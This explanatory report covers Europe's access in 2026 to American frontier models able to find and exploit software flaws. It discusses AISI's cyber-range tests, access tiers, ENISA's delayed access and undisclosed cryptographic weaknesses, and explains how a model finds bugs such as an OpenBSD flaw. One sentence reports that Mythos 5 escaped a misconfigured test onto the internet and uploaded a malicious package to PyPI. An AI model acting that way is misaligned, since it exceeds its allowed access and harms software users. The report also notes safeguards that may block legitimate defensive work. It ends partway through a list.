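# Europe's access to frontier AI models, and who receives their defensive capabilities first

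## Background: the models, their makers and Europe's cyber defenders

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and computer code, and during 2026 the best of them became able to find security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit those flaws, with little or no human help. A few American companies make nearly all of the strongest models. European governments, banks and armed forces run much the same software as everyone else, so they want to know what these models can do and use them to repair their own systems before attackers use them to break in. How soon they can do this depends largely on American companies and officials. The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, shares this problem, but its agencies are often in a different position from those in Brussels, Berlin or Paris.

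### How a model finds a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its developers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people who could fix it do not know about, so no patch exists.

People have long hunted for such mistakes by reading code and by "fuzzing", feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. A frontier model's approach is closer to reading. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic use the model to find bugs. Anthropic, an American company, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, under a scheme named Project Glasswing.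 The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and ask the model, in a paragraph or so, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible fault, runs the program to check, adds debugging code if necessary, and tries again. It then either reports that it found no bug or writes a bug report with a proof-of-concept exploit and steps to reproduce it. For a large project, the researchers first have the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting. They then run many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. A final copy reads the reports and filters out bugs that are real but trivial.

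One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Two computers that exchange data over the internet confirm to each other which bytes have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data it has sent but the other computer has not yet confirmed. When a confirmation arrives, the code checks that the end of the confirmed stretch is plausible but does not check the start. That omission is normally harmless. But if a single confirmation deletes the only gap on the list and also makes the code add a new one, the code writes to an invalid memory address and the machine crashes. Both can happen only if the start of the confirmed stretch is at or below the start of the gap and also above the highest byte confirmed so far, which looks impossible.

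It is possible because the code decides whether *a* comes before *b* by computing *a* − *b* in 32-bit arithmetic and checking whether the result is negative. This is reliable only while the two numbers lie within 2³¹ of each other. An attacker who chooses a start roughly 2³¹ away from the real data makes both comparisons true and can crash the machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues ran their procedure on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

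### Why one skill serves attack and defence

The explanation of the OpenBSD bug also shows how to fix it, by adding the missing check on the start of the stretch of data. A defender can then test the patch by sending the proof of concept's malicious data to the program and seeing whether it still crashes. The same report is also enough for an attacker who only wants to crash machines.

Taking control of a machine is harder than crashing it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three steps: finding a flaw, turning it into an "exploit primitive" (a limited but dependable ability, such as writing to a chosen place in memory), and combining primitives into a complete attack. Earlier models rarely got past the first step. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript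 engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. However, the model could not produce a working exploit for a memory flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of software that keeps cloud customers on a shared computer apart.

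Anthropic did not train the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues say the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. If that is right, a company can hardly build a model that is excellent at repair but useless for intrusion. It can train or filter the model to refuse some requests, and it can choose its customers, which is why access became an issue.

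There is also small-scale evidence that frontier models can help defenders. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests these models, spent two weeks using several of them to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, and fixed several real problems. After a fault is found, someone still has to confirm it, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

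### What AISI measured in 2026

Anthropic sells the model, and AISI offers the best outside check on the company's figures. AISI's simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

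Such tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that the best public models completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company but never all of it. Mythos Preview completed all of "The Last Ones" within weeks of that report. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, getting stuck in its ordinary office-computing part. Later in the spring, a newer version of the model solved both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous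 AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far is "Zero Energy", for which it published results on 1 December.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | none |
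| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend. The size of the gap is hard to measure because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

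The two spring ranges had deliberately vulnerable machines, no defensive software and nobody monitoring them, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. To find out, AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. It has no deliberately planted way in. A model starts on one attacking machine with network access but no login to any domain, and has to obtain the password hash of the research domain's chief administrator account.

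AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the clean sweep shown in the table. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" on its own scale of cyber capability, and AISI considers that its results support the rating.

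The result is strong, but the test had limitations. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the figures measure what the models can do rather than what a paying customer can get from them. One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the patches dated from before September. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Real networks have misconfigured routers too, but because of this one, Zero Energy is better evidence of the models' ability to spread through a network than of their ability to break into one. The range also had no security staff, and AISI did not test whether a security team would notice the attacks. In March the NCSC had found the models of that time noisy and fairly easy to detect, and a median run of 15 hours would give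 an alert team considerable time to notice.

### Where the models and the computing power are

Most European users of a frontier model never hold its trained parameters, or weights, which stay with the company. The user sends text to a data centre, where the company's chips run the model (inference) and return an answer. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, name Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as examples of frontier systems, all owned by American companies. Google does a good deal of its AI research in London, but its parent company is Californian. The main alternative comes from Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which release open-weight models that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. One of these models, Kimi K3, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts in July. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*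 (2026) says that frontier capabilities are "mainly developed outside of the EU".

AI chips follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%, while Germany and France had marginal shares. The bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives the same US and Chinese shares for 2025–26 and puts the EU below 5%, but it relies partly on Epoch AI, so it adds little independent confirmation. MUFG includes the United Kingdom in the rest of the world, which has 5%.

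Those estimates count computing power by location. By ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A data centre in Frankfurt or Dublin may therefore count towards Europe's share even though an American firm controls it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe's share by location will have changed little by 2031, when it will be about 5%. The United States itself depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

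### What each European body may do

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU can regulate products on its market, fund research, coordinate governments and protect its own offices, but it cannot direct a member state's intelligence service or army. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

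ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, advises, publishes guidance and helps national incident-response teams cooperate, but it does not defend ministries or power stations. CERT-EU defends the networks of the EU's own institutions. The Commission has asked ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, to build a platform where public authorities and infrastructure operators can try AI models on simulated systems. Participants will bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform will mainly help operators that already have access to a model.

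The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, impose fines and restrict a model's sale. The office is not a cyber defender. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the office needs to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house instead of relying on what developers attest. The Commission partly agrees. It notes that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027.

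National agencies do the daily work of defence. Germany's BSI, under the interior ministry, protects federal networks and oversees the security of critical infrastructure. France's ANSSI has a comparable job and reports to the prime minister through the secretariat for defence and national security. Both are separate from their countries' foreign intelligence services. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An American developer that supplies the NCSC is therefore dealing with part of an intelligence service that has very close American ties. AISI, a separate research organisation inside the UK science department, does not regulate companies or defend networks, but it gets early access to models. It had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

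The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Bank of England supervises those in the United Kingdom. Both can press a bank to test its defences and fix weaknesses, but the bank has to make the fixes itself. NATO protects its own networks and helps its members plan, while each member's forces look after their own systems. Its members include most EU states, the United Kingdom and the United States.

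"EU access" and "European access" are different. If a developer gives ENISA access to a model, the BSI and the German army do not automatically get it. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were European access, but they did not entitle any EU body to use the model.

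## What access means, and who received it first

News reports in 2026 used the word "access" for several different arrangements. JPMorganChase, an American bank, got Mythos Preview for its own security work. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days to measure it. Press reports in early June said ENISA had received access to Mythos, when it had only an offer. A European minister who asks for "access" could mean any of these arrangements, and a defender can do very different things under each.

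### Levels of access

A developer can keep a model inside its own laboratory, where outside defenders cannot use it and may not know it exists. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, many of its partners had already been using it for several weeks, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Defenders outside that group had no access during those weeks.

Some outsiders receive a model's findings without the model. For example, someone who has the model runs it on a web server program and sends the maintainers a bug report with a proof of concept. The maintainers can write and test a patch, and users of the program can search their logs for signs of an earlier attack. But these outsiders cannot choose which software to run the model on. A hospital's old patient database or a tax office's home-made software goes unexamined unless someone with the model decides to check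 it. The findings also need enough detail to be useful, since a defender can do almost nothing with a warning of a serious flaw in a common program if the warning doesn't name the program.

Most people use a guarded public version of a frontier model. The developer sells it to anyone, but trains it to refuse some requests and adds classifiers, separate programs that detect risky requests and block or divert them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's current guide for security professionals, recommends the public models for reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts. The safeguards may block attempts to confirm that an exploit works or to carry out a penetration test (a simulated attack with the owner's permission). A working exploit is often the best proof that a suspected flaw is real, so a defender who cannot build one may be left with a long list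 of unconfirmed flaws. Developers also find it hard to block only the dangerous work. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, is the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, and these were cautious enough at launch that they might also block some legitimate security work, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported.

Government evaluators such as AISI sometimes test a model with its safeguards off before its release. They learn what attackers may be able to do in a few months and can warn ministers and the national cyber agency. Four days is enough time to run a set of tests, but not to scan and repair a government's software.

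With operational use of a less restricted version, approved staff can have the model search their own code for flaws, build exploits to confirm them, attack their own network and write patches. They still work on the developer's terms, and the model runs in a data centre outside their control. Anthropic normally requires users in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. A European agency that uses the model this way therefore sends an American company its code and, in effect, a list of its weaknesses. Some customers are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

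Holding the weights removes that problem. The defender can run the model on a network with no internet connection, use it on secret code, retrain it to drop its refusals, and keep using it if the supplier objects. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers the weights for Mythos or Astra. European defenders can get them only for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which did less well in AISI's tests.

These levels cannot be ranked in a single order, because AISI may see a stronger model sooner than a bank with operational use does, yet be able to repair less with it. Some access also mixes the levels. In August, Anthropic began offering the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Under Anthropic's current rules, customers of these products cannot direct the model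 or see its raw output. The product's maker decides what the model does, and customers receive findings about their own systems, which is better than waiting for someone else's bug report.

### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic launched Glasswing with eleven named partners, all headquartered in the United States. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make devices or chips (Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom), and three sell network equipment or security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got the model because they build or maintain critical software.

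Members could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected this work to include penetration testing and testing compiled programs without their source code. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and committed to reporting within 90 days on what it had learned.

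At first the members kept much of this to themselves. They had asked for confidentiality agreements, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*, and in May Anthropic relaxed the rules. Members could now share findings, tools and code with security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and journalists outside the programme. Quartz (2026) adds that they had to follow responsible-disclosure norms, which in practice means giving maintainers time to patch and leaving out details that would help an attacker. A bank in the programme could therefore warn its supervisor about a flaw, but did not have to. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* relays the criticism, which seems fair to members and outsiders alike, that members still see the findings first when sharing goes through them, and that wider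 direct access would reduce this advantage.

Anthropic has published two figures for the flaws found, and they count different things. In April, it said it had itself found "thousands" of zero-day vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview over a few weeks. In June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Both figures come from the company and its partners, and both count flaws found, not flaws repaired. Membership figures also differ by source. Axios reported an expansion to more than 200 companies and governments, while Anthropic gave figures of about 50 existing partners and about 150 new ones. The new partners still had to meet security requirements before they could use the model.

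On 6 October Anthropic replaced this list with an application system, an enlarged version of its Cyber Verification Program. Applicants request one of three tiers, and every tier now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
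| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, aircraft software or interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An applicant for Defense Access must prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm some basic precautions, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access requires more. A government team must tell Anthropic its leader's name and the team's approximate size, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A national agency may be reluctant to give some of that information to a foreign company, but it can see the requirements in advance.

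Approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems, and bug hunting done independently rather than for a client. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval, which affects the many banks that hire outside firms for penetration tests. In every tier, Anthropic forbids uses including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

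Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Its example of interbank transfers brings to mind Swift, the Belgian company whose network carries payment messages between banks worldwide. If Swift applied for this tier, US officials would help decide whether to grant it access.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify their own identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. On 30 April OpenAI published a plan to bring in agencies "at every level" of American government (federal, state and local), as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*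 reports.

The application form is now called Daybreak. According to *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI lets vetted companies and security practitioners use its most capable models for work that could serve either defence or attack. Applicants must submit a complete and accurate application and be willing to supply more information before and after joining. These requirements cover how to apply, but not what would get an application approved. An early question on the form is whether the applicant is a government body or works for one.

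OpenAI's contract makes customers pay its losses if a third party brings a claim because someone misused the customer's access credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. Additional terms confine approved government users to lawful, authorised work. A public agency's lawyers could easily spend weeks on clauses like these, so there may be a delay between a developer offering "access" and the agency starting work.

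### The case for a short list, and the complaint about it

Anthropic mainly argues that it had no better way to prevent misuse. To release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, it would have needed safeguards that stop attackers without stopping defenders. In June it said that it had not built them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Until they exist, a company can control the risk mainly by choosing its users. Each new organisation also adds staff, laptops and passwords that an attacker could compromise, and anyone who broke into an approved account would get the less restricted model. The caps on user numbers and the weekly replacement of keys make sense as precautions against this.

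There is also a practical argument for limiting access. By June, verifying and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, so giving the model to many more organisations might mostly have added to the number of flaws waiting to be fixed. If only 50 organisations can have the model, it is sensible to include those that make widely used software. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a ministry in Lisbon gets the patch without needing access to the model.

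I think this is a good case for a short list, but a weaker one for a list whose named members are all American. A European maker of telecoms equipment or industrial control software could have taken one of the fifty places without making the list longer. Anthropic might answer that it could vet American companies faster and had to consult the US government, but these are arguments about convenience and jurisdiction. Commercial interest is also hard to rule out, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

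The European Commission has complained that the selection criteria are opaque, and for the spring of 2026 the complaint seems right. In April Anthropic said little more about its criteria than that members should build or maintain critical software. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for a place, according to Axios. In June Anthropic was more specific. It said that a successful attack on each new member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish the estimates or the members' names, so an organisation it left out could not check how it compared with them.

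That June criterion also fits ENISA badly, because ENISA advises governments and does not maintain software that 100 million people depend on. The EU wanted ENISA to have the model mainly so that someone in the EU's own institutions could judge what such models can do and advise the member states. If Anthropic had applied its criterion strictly, a German or French software company would have had a much better claim. So part of the disagreement was about what the programme was for, and clearer rules alone would not have settled it.

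The complaint has applied much less to Defense Access and Red Team Access since October, because Anthropic now lists the evidence it wants, gives target times, and lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days. The complaint still holds for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test important systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below, but Anthropic gives no deadline and does not explain how American officials assess a foreign applicant. The US government's role has grown over the year. In April Anthropic described "ongoing discussions" with the government, by June it had worked with the government before expanding the programme, and in October it made joint review a standard step. No European government has a comparable role. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind.

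### Who received what in 2026

The table gives the main steps, including offers and contacts that gave nobody the use of a model.

| Date in 2026 | Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 April | Eleven named American organisations and more than 40 unnamed ones | Mythos Preview for defensive work, in many cases several weeks before the announcement |
| April | AISI | Mythos Preview for testing |
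| Spring | BSI | Contacts with Anthropic, which are not the same as use of the model |
| May | European Commission | An offer of access from OpenAI |
| May | Organisations outside Glasswing | Findings, where members chose to share them |
| About 1 June | ENISA | An offer of Mythos, with the terms still open |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | A place in Glasswing, subject to security requirements |
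| From 30 June | Approved US organisations | Mythos 5, after Washington lifted an export restriction |
| August | Customers of some security companies | Mythos 5's cyber abilities inside other products |
| By 10 September | ENISA | GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| 6 October | Verified security professionals who apply | Mythos 5.1 (the programme now also covers 5.2) |
| 10–13 November | AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra before release |

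The United Kingdom got early access to Mythos, but mainly as an evaluator. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The testing gave British ministers better information than their counterparts in Berlin or Paris had, but it did not give British hospitals or banks access to the model.

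There is little evidence about whether European banks and companies received access. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. In its June announcement, Anthropic said that it wanted to add the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors, and that the new members came from more than 15 countries, but it named no European bank or company. Some may well have been among the unnamed members. A euro-area bank outside the programme could still benefit from patches to common software and from whatever a member chose to share.

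A European bank can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to respond in two days. None of the listed requirements depends on being American, and individuals may prove their identity with any country's passport. In September, after months of talks with Anthropic, ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1. Four weeks later, freelance bug hunters in Europe could apply for it online.

It is less clear whether ENISA has access to the newer versions. If its access counts as Glasswing membership, it should have moved to Specialized Access, which covers both Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's programme pages show who can apply for Mythos 5.2 but not which European bodies have it, because they name no European members.

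OpenAI divides access in a similar way. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A European company can now buy the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and can apply through Daybreak to use OpenAI's most capable models with fewer restrictions. AISI is the only European body whose early use of GPT-6.2 Astra is on record.

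### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU had to press for an offer of access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, to ask that ENISA get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Anthropic offered ENISA the model in late May, after this lobbying.

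On 2 June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. At about the same time, Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited an ENISA source who said nobody had confirmed the access yet. Both reports could be right if "received" meant that Anthropic had selected ENISA, since all the new members still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it.

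By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and then 5.1. Glasswing's June expansion had concerned an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes the June promise as access to Mythos 5. ENISA did eventually get that model, but it was probably not the one on offer at the start of June. An agency can fall a version behind during a three-month negotiation even if nobody refuses it access.

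There are three explanations for the delay, and each has some evidence behind it.

Security arrangements are the explanation that officials gave at the time. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández that the two sides were working out how to guarantee "secure access" at the European end. This fits Anthropic's conditions for all its new members and makes practical sense, because a user has to contain the model as well as protect the passwords. On 9 September, the day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. There is no evidence that this incident delayed ENISA's access, but an agency that runs such a model needs a properly isolated place to run it.

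The second explanation is contract terms. The same source spoke in June of agreeing "terms and conditions", and Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the two sides had argued for months over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. The result limits ENISA to defensive use. Somebody has to decide whether this covers writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, or testing a member state's systems at its request. ENISA's job is to help other bodies, so a licence restricted to its own network would be of little use.

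US export controls are the third. In June a government directive barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide until Washington lifted the restriction on 30 June. ENISA could not have used Mythos 5 during that time. Techzine reports that Fable 5 then returned widely, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. It is unclear whether the government insisted on this limit or Anthropic chose it. If the government insisted, export policy may explain why ENISA lacked access for most of the summer; otherwise, the directive explains only a few weeks.

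The talks over terms began before the directive and continued after it ended, so export controls cannot be the whole explanation. I give most weight to the negotiation over security and scope, since reports from both the beginning and the end of the period describe it. But nobody has published a record of the talks, and the evidence does not show how much of the three months was due to each cause.

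OpenAI was much quicker. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. An American developer could evidently supply an EU agency quickly at that date, and Washington did not prevent it. But the comparison is less damaging to Anthropic than it looks, because OpenAI had made its offer to the Commission in May and so had four months to settle terms before the release. OpenAI was also releasing GPT-6 Astra to the public, whereas Mythos 5 has never been on general sale. A week is unremarkable if ENISA received only the guarded public version. If it received the version for trusted testers, OpenAI did within about a week of release what had taken Anthropic more than three months.

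No one has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. The configuration affects what ENISA's tests can establish, because a model with its cyber safeguards on may refuse tasks it could otherwise complete. The results would then reflect the safeguards as much as the model's abilities.

An insider told Techzine that Britain's AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either, so the EU's lack of it is less likely to be the slight that some Europeans may see. It is uncertain whether European pressure helped ENISA get Mythos 5. On 2 August, five weeks before ENISA got the model, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and it had said that it would demand access if necessary. It has not said whether this influenced Anthropic. The power is meant for supervising developers, while ENISA's defensive use of Mythos 5 rests on an agreement that Anthropic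 entered voluntarily.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In late 2026 the question became who receives a model's findings. OpenAI and Anthropic separately used unreleased models to discover weaknesses in the cryptography that protects internet traffic. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

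Internet encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product takes an impractical amount of computing. If the mathematics has a weakness, an attacker needs less computing than everyone had assumed. Vendors cannot patch such a weakness, so organisations have to replace the algorithm in every program, device and certificate that uses it, which usually takes years. The likely replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The two companies say that the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the American standards institute, do not share the weaknesses, and that there is no immediate threat to the public.

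Anthropic had published earlier findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), released on 28 July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, so publication did little harm and let cryptographers everywhere check the work. The later findings concern algorithms that people rely on now, and the companies will not publish their methods.

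The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence and protects government communications, publicly referred to the discoveries on 2 December. It told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition. All three countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which includes no EU member state.

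America's NSA told at least one European agency, Britain's NCSC, about the discovery. The NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then told the Financial Times that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He almost certainly needed to know some of the substance to vouch for it. The briefing came from the NSA rather than the companies, and the NCSC's parent body, GCHQ, is the NSA's closest foreign partner. Britain's early knowledge may owe more to that relationship than to AISI's testing agreements with the developers.

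The evidence suggests that EU agencies were not told in advance. On 4 December, Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026) relayed a Politico report that EU governments were worried Washington was not giving them full information, and that officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public without enough reliable facts. The BSI recommended a rapid move to quantum-safe cryptography on 3 December (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). This is weak evidence of advance notice, because an agency could issue such advice within a day based on the NSA's public warning, and the BSI already had good reason to favour the change. I know of no evidence that the United States or the companies told ENISA, the BSI or France's ANSSI in advance. One of them may still have received a confidential warning, since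 intelligence services do not usually announce these.

European authorities could still respond without the details, but setting priorities was harder. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the Commission said it shared the American concern and wanted to speed up its planned Quantum Act, and that German officials did not rule out earlier deadlines for the change. An agency that knows which algorithm is weaker, and by how much, can tell a bank whether to begin with its payment signatures or its remote-access connections, and whether longer keys would help in the meantime. If it knows only that a weakness exists, it has to tell everyone to replace everything as fast as they can. A large organisation may need years for that, and will protect some of its systems in the wrong order.

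There is a serious argument for telling very few people. With an ordinary software flaw, the finder informs the maintainer, waits for a patch and then publishes. A mathematical weakness has no maintainer, and a small hint about where to look might be enough for another laboratory to rediscover it. The companies pointed out that American labs are "not the only research labs". If they had informed 27 governments, somebody might well have leaked it.

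But this argument does not require leaving out every EU state. Protecting government secrets is part of the job of the BSI and ANSSI, and the United States could have briefed a few people in each, as it did in London. It may have judged the risk too great, or it may have used the channels it already had. Either way, American officials and two American companies decided how much other governments would learn about algorithms that those governments also use. Clark and Roussi (2026) reported on 7 December, in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, that European cybersecurity officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judges of whether their digital infrastructure is safe. ENISA uses Mythos 5, but that gives it no obvious way to check the agencies' claims, because the companies made the discoveries with models that nobody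 in Brussels has.

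## How much it matters to receive a capability first

The lobbying for ENISA's access assumed that waiting was dangerous. The argument behind that assumption has four premises:

1. The model finds flaws that matter to the defender, meaning flaws that an attacker would actually use.
2. Attackers will soon have an equally good tool.
3. The defender can repair the flaws before then.
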